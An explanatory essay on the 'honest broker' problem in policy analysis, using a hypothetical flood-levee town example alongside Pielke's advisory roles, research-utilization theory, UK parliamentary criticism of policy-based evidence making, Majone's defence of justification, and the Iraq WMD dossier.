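# The honest broker problem: when policy analysis justifies decisions instead of informing them

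## What is the honest broker problem?

Policy analysis helps a decision-maker, such as a minister, agency head, legislature or town council, compare possible courses of action by their likely effects, costs and uncertainties. Analysts usually present their work as neutral information for the decision-maker to use in choosing. But people also commission and write analysis to defend a choice they have already made, and it can look just like a neutral comparison. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. uses the term "honest broker" for an adviser who clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. The honest broker problem is the difficulty of getting such advice and of recognizing it.

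### A town and its river

Take a town with 200 homes on low ground beside a river. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) A serious flood has a 2 percent chance of happening in any given year and would do $30 million of damage, so the town can expect to lose $600,000 a year on average. The council has four options. It can build a levee, which is a bank that holds the river back. It can buy the homes and clear the land, install a warning system, or do nothing. An analyst draws up this table:

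| Option | Cost now | Expected flood damage per year afterwards | Other effects | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | $18 million | $100,000 | Pushes some floodwater onto farms downstream | How often the river will rise above the bank |
| Buyout | $40 million | $50,000 | Removes nearly all danger to life; ends a neighbourhood | How many owners will agree to sell |
| Warning system | $1 million | $500,000 | Gets most people out in time; the houses still flood | Whether people will leave when a siren sounds at night |
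| Do nothing | $0 | $600,000 | Leaves people in danger | How often serious floods will come |

If we add fifty years of expected damage to the upfront cost, ignoring interest and upkeep, the levee is cheapest at $23 million. The warning system totals $26 million, doing nothing $30 million and the buyout $42.5 million. But if the chance of a serious flood is really 1 percent a year rather than 2 percent, all the damage figures halve. The warning system is then cheapest at $13.5 million, and the levee, at $20.5 million, costs more than doing nothing ($15 million). A few decades of river records may not be enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, so a careful analyst would show the council both sets of totals. In the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript*, Pielke makes a similar point, saying that people who build a bridge or a library on a floodplain can waste money by spending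 either too little or too much on preparing for floods.

Even a perfect flood estimate wouldn't settle what the council should do. At the 2 percent figure, the buyout costs $19.5 million more than the levee over fifty years and moves people almost completely out of the river's way. The council has to decide whether that is worth the money and the breakup of a neighbourhood, and whether the town may push water onto farmers who have no vote in its elections. Many analysts would put a price on each of these things, but the prices would be judgements about what matters, and the council is entitled to judge differently. With the table, those judgements stay with the council, which is accountable to the town for them.

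### Informing and recommending

The analyst could stop at the table or add a line underneath: "Build the levee." Political scientists separated these two jobs long before Pielke did. In 1956 Harold Lasswell, who did much to found the academic study of policy, described seven functions that all governments perform to some extent. *A Diamond in the Rough* (Weible, Cairney and Yordy, 2022) revisits his list, which starts with "intelligence" and "recommending". Intelligence here means information and planning of every kind, not just espionage. Recommending, which Lasswell also called "promotion", means pressing the government to decide in a particular way. The table serves the intelligence function, and the line underneath counts as recommending, at least once the analyst presses the council to act on it. Lasswell didn't assign each function to a separate office, so one analyst can do both in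 the same document.

People who worked in intelligence had their own version of this argument. In *Strategic Intelligence*, Sherman Kent pictured scholars inside the bureaucracy who would make sense of the outside world for policy planners. Willmoore Kendall rejected that picture in a 1949 review. According to the CIA's *Kent Kendall Debate 1949*, he thought intelligence should directly help "politically responsible" leaders reach their goals, largely by identifying the parts of an issue that the United States could influence. Kendall had a point, because an analyst can write a good report on the river's fish that contains nothing the council can use. But an analyst who works that closely with a leader's goals will also find it easier to produce findings that suit those goals.

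In the United States, policy analysis became a profession in the 1960s. Radin (1997), in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, traces its beginnings to a planning and budgeting system in the Department of Defense. The early analysts came largely from economics and operations research, worked for top officials and had great confidence in their methods. Their early writings hardly discuss politics. By the mid-1970s, analysis offices had spread through all levels of the federal agencies, and analysts from different offices increasingly argued against each other. Interest groups, congressional committees and think tanks had analysts too. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky explained the growth by saying, "It takes one to beat one." Koehler (1975), in *The Study, Analysis, and Advice Industry*, was already describing this work as an industry that could improve public decisions but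 could also influence them inappropriately.

By the 1990s, Radin thought, the line between analysts and advocates had blurred in places. David Lyon of the California Policy Institute told the profession's research conference that the growth in jobs was for people who could write pithy, ideological briefs to sell a partisan position. Yet analysts still described their work in the old way. Radin tells of one policy staff who said their role was to advise the Secretary of their department, though none of them had ever had direct contact with the Secretary.

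### Pielke's five roles

Pielke wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007) mainly for scientists, who were then deep in fights over climate change and stem cells, but its framework applies to any expert. In an April 2007 column, now in a University of Colorado collection, Pielke introduced the framework with an analogy Al Gore had just used before Congress. Gore said that if your baby has a fever and the doctor says to intervene, you take action. Pielke objected that the parents hardly figure in this story. A doctor could publish a study of fever medicines without ever meeting them, answer their questions about ibuprofen and acetaminophen, hand them a packet of medicine and tell them to give it to the child, or go through all the treatments with them, including waiting to see. The parents' preference among these will depend on how ill the child is and how much they know.

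The four kinds of doctor correspond to four roles, which Pielke derives from two beliefs an expert may hold, one about science and one about democracy. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, described both beliefs in a critical review for American Scientist (2008).

The expert may hold one of two views of science. Under the linear model, agreement on the facts must come first, and at least some of the time it then settles what to do. Under what Pielke calls the stakeholder model, science for policy is never quite free of values, and the needs of the people who will use it should have some influence on how experts produce it.

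Pielke names the two views of democracy after James Madison, the fourth US president, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the Madisonian view, politics is a competition between interest groups, and experts use their knowledge to serve one group or another, as other advocates do. Schattschneider started from the fact that everybody is ignorant about most things. *The Dilemmas of Democracy* (Pielke 2025) quotes his description of democracy as "a form of collaboration of ignorant people and experts". For example, people can buy a car without being automotive engineers, as long as somebody sets out what the cars can do. *Model 7*, from the Swiss web guide naturalsciences.ch, uses Pielke's other label for Schattschneider's view, "elite conflict", because leaders and experts compete with ideas.

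Cross the two beliefs and there are four cells:

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| Madison: interest groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: experts clarify, others choose | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The pure scientist looks a bit odd in the Madison row. This person is supposed to publish findings and let the competing groups use them as they like. Pielke isn't sure that pure scientists exist. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke points out that whoever pays for research usually expects some use from it. All four roles are ideal types that real advisers only approximate.

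The fifth role, the stealth advocate, has no cell of its own. A stealth advocate does what the issue advocate does while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. The label predates the book. Pielke (2006), in *When scientists politicize science*, credits "stealth issue advocacy" to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Here is how each of the five might deal with the town:

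- A pure scientist publishes a study of how often the river has flooded since records began. The council may or may not come across it.
- A science arbiter waits for questions. If the council asks how high the water would rise in a serious flood, the arbiter gives a height and a margin of error, and offers no opinion on levees.
- An issue advocate tells the council to buy the homes, and gives the reason: no family should have to sleep where the river can reach them.
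- An honest broker brings the table, works it out for both flood estimates, and perhaps adds a row that nobody had thought of, such as raising the houses on piers.
- A stealth advocate wants the buyout too, but tells the council that according to the science the flood zone is unsafe to live in.

In the last example, the word "unsafe" hides a judgment. Hydrology can provide a probability, but somebody still has to decide how much danger is too much, and the stealth advocate has decided it for the council without mentioning that there was a decision to make. Pielke gave the Free Mind Podcast a real example of the same move, the claim that science says the world must cut emissions by 50 percent by 2030. The claim omits a condition, since the cut follows if the world wants a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, a target that governments chose in a negotiation. Someone who states that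 condition, says that they care about the target and then calls for the cut is an open advocate, and Pielke does not object to that. He distinguishes open from stealth advocacy by how open the speaker is about taking a side.

### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke uses a thought experiment, which Jasanoff's review retells, to show which role suits which occasion. Fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. If the same people had to decide whether their community should permit abortion, more information might not bring the two sides together.

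Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts between the two situations. In tornado politics, people use information to evaluate their alternatives and want comprehensive analysis, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify decisions they have already made, so selective analysis suits them better. Pielke doesn't regard either kind of politics as better, so using analysis to justify a decision isn't wrong in itself. When two campaigns argue over abortion, everyone involved knows that each side chose its studies to support its position.

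Pielke's advice on roles follows from this. Where people broadly share values and the scientific uncertainty is manageable, the pure scientist and the science arbiter will do. Where values conflict, or where people contest the science itself, Pielke thinks an expert should be either an open advocate or an honest broker. That second description covers most political issues. The town's decision has some of each kind of politics in it. How loud the siren must be is a tornado question, since nobody on the council is in favour of people sleeping through a flood. Whether to clear the neighbourhood is much closer to the abortion debate, and a better flood model won't settle it. (Jasanoff objects that new knowledge can itself move an issue from one category to the other.)

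Pielke argues that trouble starts when experts treat abortion politics as though it were tornado politics. The linear model encourages this. If facts settle policy, whoever wins the argument about the facts also wins the policy, so everyone with a stake in the policy has a reason to fight over the facts. Pielke's main example is the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. Prominent scientists attacked the book, and some threatened its publisher with a boycott. They reasoned that because Lomborg's science was wrong, the politics of anyone who accepted it must be wrong too. Lomborg relied on the linear model just as much, writing that there is "no other basis for sound political decisions" than the best scientific evidence.

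Both sides discussed policy in only two areas, forests and climate, and the linear model failed in both. Lomborg and the critics disagreed about the science of forests but agreed about what to do. They largely agreed about climate science but disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, was worth having. If Pielke has described the debate correctly, agreement on the facts was unnecessary for agreement on policy in the first case and insufficient in the second. Two examples from one debate are enough to refute the linear model as a general rule, but they can't show how often facts settle political arguments. Pielke (2007), in *The big picture, science, and democracy*, makes the much stronger claim that science can directly resolve political conflicts only in the simplest decisions. That claim needs more evidence than the Lomborg debate provides.

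Laws, as well as scientists, keep the linear model going. In *Devaluing Science* (2007), a mostly friendly review of Pielke's book, the law professor Jonathan Adler criticizes Pielke for overlooking statutes. Under the US Clean Air Act, Adler writes, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers public health, it has to regulate, even if the required measures are impractical or would do little good. Such a law gives interest groups a strong reason to fight over the finding, because the finding determines whether the agency must regulate.

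### What Pielke does not claim

Pielke does not insist that experts be honest brokers, though Jasanoff and the Swiss guide both take this to be his preference. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he grants issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy" and warns only that they are crowding out the other roles. In the later online series of the same name, he tells students that they may play any role they like, though he advises against stealth advocacy.

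Pielke also doesn't expect much of brokers who work alone. Experts disagree about what the science says, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a real policy question. So Pielke thinks committees should do both the arbitration and the brokering, ideally committees with some authority and good connections to policymakers. The town would do better with a panel that included a hydrologist, an economist and someone who lives in the flood zone than with one consultant, however fair-minded.

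Sometimes nobody needs a broker. If the builders are lobbying for the levee, the residents' association for sirens, an environmental group for the buyout and the taxpayers' league for doing nothing, the council will hear about all four options anyway. Brokers are useful when the options are unclear, or when the right one doesn't exist yet. Pielke's example is the ozone layer. While some scientists argued for or against regulating the chemicals that were destroying it, others were inventing substitutes, which helped persuade industry to accept regulation. The inventors widened the choice by doing much more than providing a neutral summary.

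### Why neutral analysis is worth imitating

People listen to a neutral comparison because they assume it could have come out differently. If the council believes the analyst would have ranked the warning system first had the numbers favoured it, then a table that ranks the levee first is a reason to build the levee. A report from the levee builders' association doesn't give the council the same reason, even if it contains the same numbers. So anyone who wants the levee would much rather have the analyst's table than the association's report, and a report that passes for neutral analysis is nearly as useful to them.

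Pielke saw this in the fight over Lomborg's book. *Scientific American* published its attacks on the book under a headline about science defending itself. Pielke commented, in a passage Adler quotes, that a more accurate headline would have described one political perspective defending itself against another, and would have carried "far less authority". Politicians can also use that authority. Pielke argues that if experts can promise an answer, a politician can avoid a hard decision, or at least leave it to a successor. Demand for neutral-looking analysis therefore comes from politicians avoiding decisions as well as from people trying to win arguments.

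A finished policy recommendation may give readers very little evidence of what influenced it. In 2005 a panel of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration considered whether three painkillers should be on the market. It voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The *New York Times*, which Pielke quotes, then searched medical journals and other public records and found that ten of the 32 advisers had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Without those ten, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Pielke takes this as clear evidence that the company ties affected the votes, but it is weaker evidence than that, since drug companies may well hire experts who already think highly of their drugs. Still, someone who read only the panel's recommendation would not have known to ask about those ties.

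The council could be in the same position. Suppose the mayor promised voters a levee last spring and ordered the study in the summer. The analyst knows about the promise, calculates the totals at 2 percent and never mentions 1 percent. The council gets a table that lists four options, includes a column for uncertainties and shows the levee as the cheapest. An analyst who had never heard of the promise and sincerely thought 2 percent was the best estimate could have sent the same table.

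## How can one tell whether an analysis informed a decision or only justified it?

To find out whether the mayor's promise shaped the flood study, the council would have to look at what people did with the study. Political scientists have studied such uses since the 1970s under the name "research utilization", and they soon noticed that people mean very different things by "using" a study.

### Seven ways to use a study

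In 1979 the sociologist Carol Weiss described seven of these meanings. The table below follows AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, and adds invented examples from the town.

| Weiss's model | How research gets used | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | Basic research leads to applied research, and then to something people adopt | A university develops a cheap river sensor and the town buys ten |
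| Problem-solving | People agree on a goal and look for research on how to reach it | The council wants smaller flood losses and orders a comparison of four options |
| Interactive | Researchers, journalists, planners, politicians and interest groups pool what they know | A hydrologist spends months talking with farmers, builders and councillors |
| Political | People who have already taken a stand use research as ammunition | The mayor reads out the levee's total at a public meeting |
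| Tactical | People use the existence of research, whatever its findings | The mayor tells angry residents that a study is under way |
| Enlightenment | Ideas from many studies slowly change how people see a problem | Councillors come to think that a town can live with some floods |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the fashions of the time | Wetlands are in vogue, so funders pay for wetland studies and towns plan wetlands |

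Most people who ask whether an analysis informed a decision have the problem-solving model in mind. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to work that way, because so many conditions have to be met. Someone with the authority to decide must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and someone must work out which information is needed. The findings must then be clear, well supported and understandable, reach the decision-makers before they decide, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss accepted that studies sometimes affect decisions directly, but usually only narrow, low-level ones. For example, a study of how loud a town's siren should be is more likely to affect the decision than a study of whether to clear a neighbourhood.

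Weiss didn't condemn the political model. A finding is more likely to make a difference when partisans will fight for it. But Weiss asked that all sides have access to the research.

Later writers usually shorten the list to three kinds of use. In instrumental use, people act on the findings in a specific, direct way. In conceptual use, the findings change how people understand a problem without settling any particular choice. In symbolic use, people cite research to support a position it did not shape. Weiss's political and tactical models are both symbolic, and her enlightenment model is conceptual.

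Conceptual use causes trouble for anyone trying to sort analyses into those that informed a decision and those that merely justified it. Carrie Conaway, who used to run research for the Massachusetts education department, thinks it is probably far more common than instrumental use and much harder to observe. A councillor who read a book about floodplains ten years ago may vote differently because of it and not remember the book. So a study may have no visible effect on a decision and still have been more than decoration. (This slow influence isn't always a good thing. Weiss warned that bad generalizations spread in the same way as good ones, and that advocates of almost any policy can find some to suit them.)

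### Borrowing credibility and backing a position

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of symbolic use. In legitimising use, an organization draws on research to look like a body that makes sound decisions, and so strengthens its claim to money or powers. The findings hardly matter for this purpose. They matter a great deal in substantiating use, where an organization draws on research to back a particular position against opponents.

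Boswell expects legitimising use mostly in organizations that others judge by what they say and decide rather than by their results. Substantiating use requires that a policy be contested and that the people contesting it accept evidence as a proper way to settle the dispute. In Pielke's terms, it is most likely where people conduct abortion politics as though it were tornado politics.

Boswell's example of legitimising use is the European Migration Network. The European Commission's justice department set it up in 2002 to supply research and data on immigration and asylum, officially to improve policy. But at first the Commission had no clear idea what the network should study. A study of migrants who return home voluntarily was due several months too late for the governments' discussions of the subject. Another, on the reception of asylum seekers, came out after the relevant directive was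 in force. Outside the small team that ran the network, few of the department's staff knew about its studies. Meanwhile, the Commission printed large numbers of shiny brochures about the network and posted them to members of the European Parliament.

The late studies may just show bad planning. But the department also advertised research to parliamentarians that its own policy staff had barely heard of, which is harder to explain unless it wanted to be seen to have the research. Boswell interviewed only nine officials for the article, and chose this department because it seemed especially likely to use research symbolically. The case therefore shows that legitimising use happens, but not how common it is.

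Boswell's example of substantiating use comes from the same network. By about 2005 the Commission was giving priority to topics that might help its case for common European policies, such as migrant workers in the health sector and highly skilled migrants. These topics were sensitive, or governments had blocked discussion of them, and Boswell suspects that the Commission hoped to make governments more receptive by getting them used to discussing them. A senior official described the health study more modestly, as "a little bit of information gathering". A plainer example comes from Britain. According to Power to Persuade's *Can debates on immigration be 'evidence-based'?*, ministers began commissioning research on the effects of immigration around 1999, and until the mid-2000s political speeches often cited findings about its economic benefits. The ministers may well have believed those findings,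 as research can be used to substantiate a policy without anyone lying.

An official can use the same researcher both to inform decisions and to justify them. For *Galvanizers, Guides, Champions, and Shields*, Abby Haynes and colleagues (2011) interviewed 32 Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about how they used public health researchers. The interviewees went to researchers for new ideas, for clarification and advice, for help in persuading other people, and for defence when critics attacked a policy. The first two uses look like informing and the last two like justifying. But the categories overlapped, so it makes more sense to ask what a researcher did on a given occasion than to sort researchers into brokers and hired advocates. The interviewees were describing their own behaviour, and they probably weren't typical, since public health researchers had picked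 them out as people who engaged with research.

### What the Commons committee condemned, and what it allowed

People in British politics call ordering research to back a decision already made "policy-based evidence making". Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the European Commission, illustrated it with an imaginary commissioner who decides over the weekend to ban credit cards because they lead to debt, and on Monday tells an official to find the evidence.

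The phrase entered the official record in November 2006, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used it in a report on scientific advice. The committee did not invent it; the epidemiologist Michael Marmot had played on the same words in the title of a 2004 BMJ article. The phrase is also easy to think of. *Policy v. Evidence* (2009), a post on the blog Heresy Corner, describes coining it independently and then finding it in the committee's report.

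The committee said that ministers should not pick out evidence to support a policy they had already agreed, or commission research to justify it. But it didn't demand that every policy rest on evidence. Its chair, Phil Willis (2006), said in a talk, *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making*, that the government had every right to make policies without evidence. His examples were the ban on fox hunting, which had a mainly political or ideological basis, and the government's decision to drop planned rises in fuel tax when people protested. He said ministers could even contradict the evidence, perhaps for very good reason, provided they admitted it. He called it unacceptable to claim that a policy was evidence-based when it wasn't, or to commission, publish or cite evidence in a biased way to affirm a decision.

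This is close to Pielke's distinction between open and stealth advocacy, applied to ministers. The committee's main example was the British system for classifying illegal drugs, which was supposed to reflect how harmful each drug was. The committee found that the Home Office also used the classes to "send messages" about drugs, that it had been far from clear about this, and that nobody had evidence that the messages worked.

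Ministers can also leave a false impression without making a claim. When the education secretary Ruth Kelly banned junk food from school canteens in 2005, Willis said, she never claimed to have evidence that the ban would work. People assumed she had some because the government had talked so much about evidence-based policy.

In its reply, published in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2007), the government accepted that political judgement properly influences decisions. It was less keen on the committee's proposal that departments should state how strong the evidence was whenever they called a policy evidence-based, but promised to consider whether that could be made workable.

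### Four tests

An outsider who wants to know whether an analysis informed a decision can start by checking which came first. Open Rights Group's *ID card* quotes the same committee, which was surprised to learn in a separate inquiry into identity cards that the Home Office had chosen which biometrics (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints) to use before it had finished gathering evidence. Decisions can also come before the results of pilot schemes. William Solesbury, a specialist in evidence and policy, told the committee that ministers often want to expand pilots before the results are ready. A government review had said in 2003 that there was no point in running a pilot if the policy was "cast in stone". The order of events also matters in the argument over the Climate Working Group, five researchers whom the US energy secretary convened in 2025. Their report was soon used to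 support the case for repealing climate rules.

Timing can mislead because people who prefer an option early may still change their minds. Scientists usually have a hypothesis before they run an experiment, and a mayor who promises a levee in spring may drop it in autumn if the figures are bad. Timing can also make a decision look better informed than it was. If the mayor had kept quiet until the study came out, the decision would seem to follow from it, even if everyone in the town hall had known for a year what the study was supposed to find.

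The counterfactual test is more direct. We check whether the decision would have changed if the analysis had come out differently. With the town's figures, we can calculate where it should change. Let *p* be the chance of a serious flood each year, in percent. Over fifty years, in millions of dollars, the levee costs 18 + 2.5*p* and the warning system costs 1 + 12.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1.7. If the council cares only about cost, it should build the levee when *p* is above 1.7 and install the warning system when *p* is a little below. A mayor who would still build the levee at 1.5 percent is not basing the choice on these totals.

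Nobody can see what the mayor would have done if the study had found something different. If it finds 2 percent and the mayor builds the levee, an open-minded mayor and a stubborn one have behaved identically. The mayor may not know either, since people are poor judges of how they would have reacted to news they never got. An outsider can check whether the mayor has ever dropped a plan because of an earlier study. It also helps to ask the mayor, before the result comes in, at what percentage the decision would change.

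The test can also mislead if we apply it to the wrong decision. Studies of the British National Health Service might well change where it builds a hospital or which treatments it pays for, but a crude version of the test would count them all as justification because they don't usually lead anyone to consider abolishing the service. Similarly, a study that could never have stopped the town's levee may still have determined its height.

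One can also check whether the analyst compared the chosen policy with real alternatives. In a 2024 post on a London School of Economics blog, Christian Gade makes comparison the first of three conditions that policymakers must meet before they can justifiably call a policy evidence-based. First, they need evidence about the effects of their policy relative to at least one alternative. Second, that evidence must favour their policy according to a preference they actually hold, such as wanting fewer released prisoners to reoffend. Third, they must be able to explain both the evidence and the preference. Gade points out that without the second condition, any policy could meet the standard, because someone could hold a preference that favours it.

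Requiring an analysis to include at least one alternative is a weak test, because a bad alternative satisfies it. If the levee study had compared the levee only with doing nothing, the levee would have won by $7 million at the 2 percent figure, and the council would never have heard of the warning system. Adding hopeless options, such as moving the whole town uphill, wouldn't help. An outsider needs to know a fair amount about floods to notice which option is missing. Some honest analyses also include no alternatives, because the decision-maker asked only for a prediction, for example how high the water would rise.

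The last test is whether findings that the decision-maker didn't want became public anyway. Tim Hope, a criminologist at Keele University who had worked with the Home Office, told the Commons committee about two case studies of burglary reduction that the department had commissioned. According to Hope, it decided to write up only one, presumably because burglary had fallen more there. Hope also alleged that officials had told other researchers at the last minute not to present their papers at a 2003 conference. The committee said it could not judge whether the allegations were true, but it asked the government's chief scientific adviser to look into allegations like these without waiting for a formal complaint, because academics who rely on a department for funding may be afraid to make one.

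Publishing an unwelcome finding is good evidence that somebody was willing to hear it. A decision not to publish is harder to interpret, because the study may simply be badly done. In the migration network's first big study, many of the national reports were late or uneven in quality, and the summary was also politically controversial. The Commission cancelled the launch in 2005 and published the study the next year after heavy editing. Its decisions could easily have been partly quality control and partly suppression. A department can also avoid unwelcome findings, and any need to suppress them, by not asking the question.

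Publicity is also a poor guide to influence, and the most publicized studies may be the ones that had the least effect on policy. Boswell points out that governments advertise research when it makes them look competent or supports their arguments. When research has helped them improve a policy, they gain little by mentioning it, and some organizations are reluctant to give credit.

### Majone's defence of justifying a decision afterwards

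Suppose the levee study fails all four tests. The mayor chose before seeing it and would have built the levee whatever it found, the only alternative it considered was doing nothing, and the totals for 1 percent were never published. The levee could still be the right choice, and the study's reasons for it could still be good. The policy scholar Giandomenico Majone thought that people who sneer at "rationalizations" forget this.

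Majone's argument begins with how little anyone can prove about policy. In *Policies as Theories*, Majone (1980) lists three conditions for an objective test of whether a decision was correct. We must be able to separate its effects from everything else that is going on, have a well-tested theory connecting means to ends, and agree on the ends. The test is impossible if any condition fails. The levee probably fails the first, since a flood with a 2 percent annual chance comes about once in fifty years, and fails the third once the farmers downstream are considered. The blog post *Producers of policy arguments* quotes a similar passage from Majone's 1989 book, which says that proof is possible only if we assume that values don't conflict and that the analyst has all the relevant information, including everyone's future preferences.

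If nobody can prove that a decision is right, decision-makers have to give reasons for it that other people can accept. They also need other people's cooperation, because one person rarely makes and carries out a decision alone in a large organization. Majone's 1989 book *Evidence, Argument and Persuasion in the Policy Process* therefore describes policy analysts as producers of arguments for public debate. Majone thinks improving the debate would do more good than developing supposedly objective measures of results.

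On this view, it doesn't much matter how the decision-maker first came to favour the policy. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and no chemist rejects the structure for that reason. Judges may have a hunch about a case long before they write their opinion, but a higher court can review the opinion without knowing about the hunch. If the mayor likes levees because a grandfather built them, that is no objection to the levee. Critics can still check the flood damage and construction costs, and they can do it better once the mayor has written the reasons down.

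Majone's 1980 paper goes further and defends campaigning for an idea before all the evidence is available. Galileo campaigned for Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, although some of the important evidence for it arrived only about 300 years after Copernicus announced it. Majone argues that without such campaigning, a good new idea may be abandoned before anyone can test it properly. I think the example supports his argument less than it seems to, because Galileo turned out to be right. Plenty of people have campaigned just as hard for ideas that were wrong, and nobody could have distinguished them from Galileo by their enthusiasm. Majone does add that persuasion may support rational analysis but not replace it.

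In a 2010 article for business readers, *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon distinguish evidence that determines a decision, evidence that informs one alongside other considerations, and evidence that managers gather to support a decision they have already made. They conclude that the last kind is not necessarily bad. A company that has picked a factory site on its founder's instinct still has to explain the choice to its bank, and figures are more useful to the bank than an account of that instinct.

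But the bank is better off only if it can check the figures and refuse the loan. Majone's defence similarly requires that people can refute the published reasons and that a successful refutation can change the choice. The fox hunting ban met this standard reasonably well. Its supporters argued largely on moral grounds, which opponents could attack directly, and Parliament could have voted the other way. Drug classification met it poorly. Two scientists, David Nutt and Colin Blakemore, proposed a new system based on degrees of harm, and according to Willis the home secretary sidelined it without explanation. As long as the Home Office was also using the classes to send messages, and wasn't clear about doing so, critics could refute every argument about a drug's harm without changing its class.

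An analysis can be capable of changing the choice even if one bad result wouldn't end the policy. Borrowing from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, Majone explains this by describing a lasting policy as a core of commitments surrounded by arrangements that people can adjust. The core of Britain's health service is that people should get care according to need. Its supporters shield that core from criticism for a while and change the arrangements around it, since otherwise they would abandon every policy at the first difficulty. As a rough test of when the shielding has gone on too long, Lakatos proposed that a research programme is stagnating if its supporters only ever explain results after they happen. Majone admits that a similar test is even harder to apply to policies. But if supporters can't name any result that would count against their policy, they are no longer offering reasons that anyone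 could refute.

The defence also depends on who is reading. Majone is right that motives are irrelevant to the quality of an argument, but most readers of policy analysis never see the whole argument. A hydrologist can check the levee study line by line and ignore the mayor's motives, but five part-time councillors with a week to read it have to take much of it on trust, so it matters a lot to them whether the analyst was working towards a predetermined answer. They can still learn something from a document they know was written to persuade them.

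The mayor's promise last spring doesn't have to ruin the study. The mayor could publish the totals for all four options under both flood estimates, state that the levee is the best option on cost alone only if the chance of a flood is above 1.7 percent, and agree to reopen the question if better river records show that the chance is lower. If those records then show a 1 percent chance and the mayor says the levee was always meant to create construction jobs, the council will know that the numbers it debated all year were not the reason for the levee.

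## What happened in cases where analysis was made to fit a decision?

The town council saw only the finished table. In a few real disputes, outsiders have also seen the drafts and emails through inquiries, lawsuits and leaks, so they can tell who asked for which change and what reason they gave. These disputes are good evidence of how people make an analysis fit a decision. They don't reliably show how often it happens, because few people go to court over a study that everybody trusts.

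### Iraq's weapons, 2002–03

On August 26, 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney told an audience of veterans there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, meaning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The American intelligence agencies did not finish their main assessment of the question until five weeks later. In July, after a visit to Washington, the head of the British intelligence service MI6 had told Prime Minister Tony Blair that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", according to the minutes. People still argue about whether "fixed" meant falsified or only attached. A few days after that meeting, Blair wrote to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Neither Bush nor Blair had ordered an invasion yet, but both had a strong preference before their analysts wrote the papers that the public would see.

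In September, Blair promised the public a dossier on Iraq's weapons. John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that prepares intelligence assessments for British ministers, took charge of the drafting. In Washington, senators who would soon vote on authorizing a war asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of US intelligence agencies on a subject. An Estimate usually takes months, but the agencies wrote this one in about three weeks.

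In 2003, Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, published emails that reveal two changes to the British dossier. A draft said that Iraq's army "may" be able to use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, pointed out that this was weaker than the wording in the summary, and the "may" was removed. Another draft sentence described Saddam as ready to use such weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, called this "a bit of a problem" because it helped people who argued that only an attack would make Iraq dangerous. Scarlett took the condition out. He told Hutton he had gone back to the intelligence before changing anything, which may well be true, but Powell had objected to the sentence's effect on the argument, not its accuracy.

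In the classified American Estimate, the agencies introduced many conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess" and admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. They left that admission and many of those phrases out of the public version. Voters therefore read the agencies' opinions as fact, although senators with access to the classified version could see that they were opinions.

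After the invasion, American inspectors searched Iraq and reported in 2004 that they had found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The judgment about the weapons was wrong, and it was also reported with too much certainty. These are separate failures. Suppose an agency thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq has chemical weapons. If it reports 80 percent and Iraq turns out to have none, the agency was unlucky or weighed its evidence badly, but it didn't mislead anyone. If it writes "beyond doubt" instead, it misleads its readers about how sure it is, even if the weapons turn up.

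Much of the mistaken belief looks like honest error. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, and intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also suspected it was still hiding something. A defector known as Curveball made up claims about mobile germ factories. In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the Estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. The committee blamed groupthink, saying that analysts had presumed Iraq had active weapons programmes and read ambiguous evidence as confirming this. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, although some of its Democratic members disagreed. Lord Butler's British review, published the same month, found no deliberate distortion in the British assessments.

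The overstated certainty is harder to excuse. In the dossier's foreword, Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Scarlett's committee had been warning ministers that the intelligence was limited. Butler called the dossier's failure to make those warnings clear enough a serious weakness, and wrote that the dossier's judgments went to "(although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available". Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the British inquiry into the war, said in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

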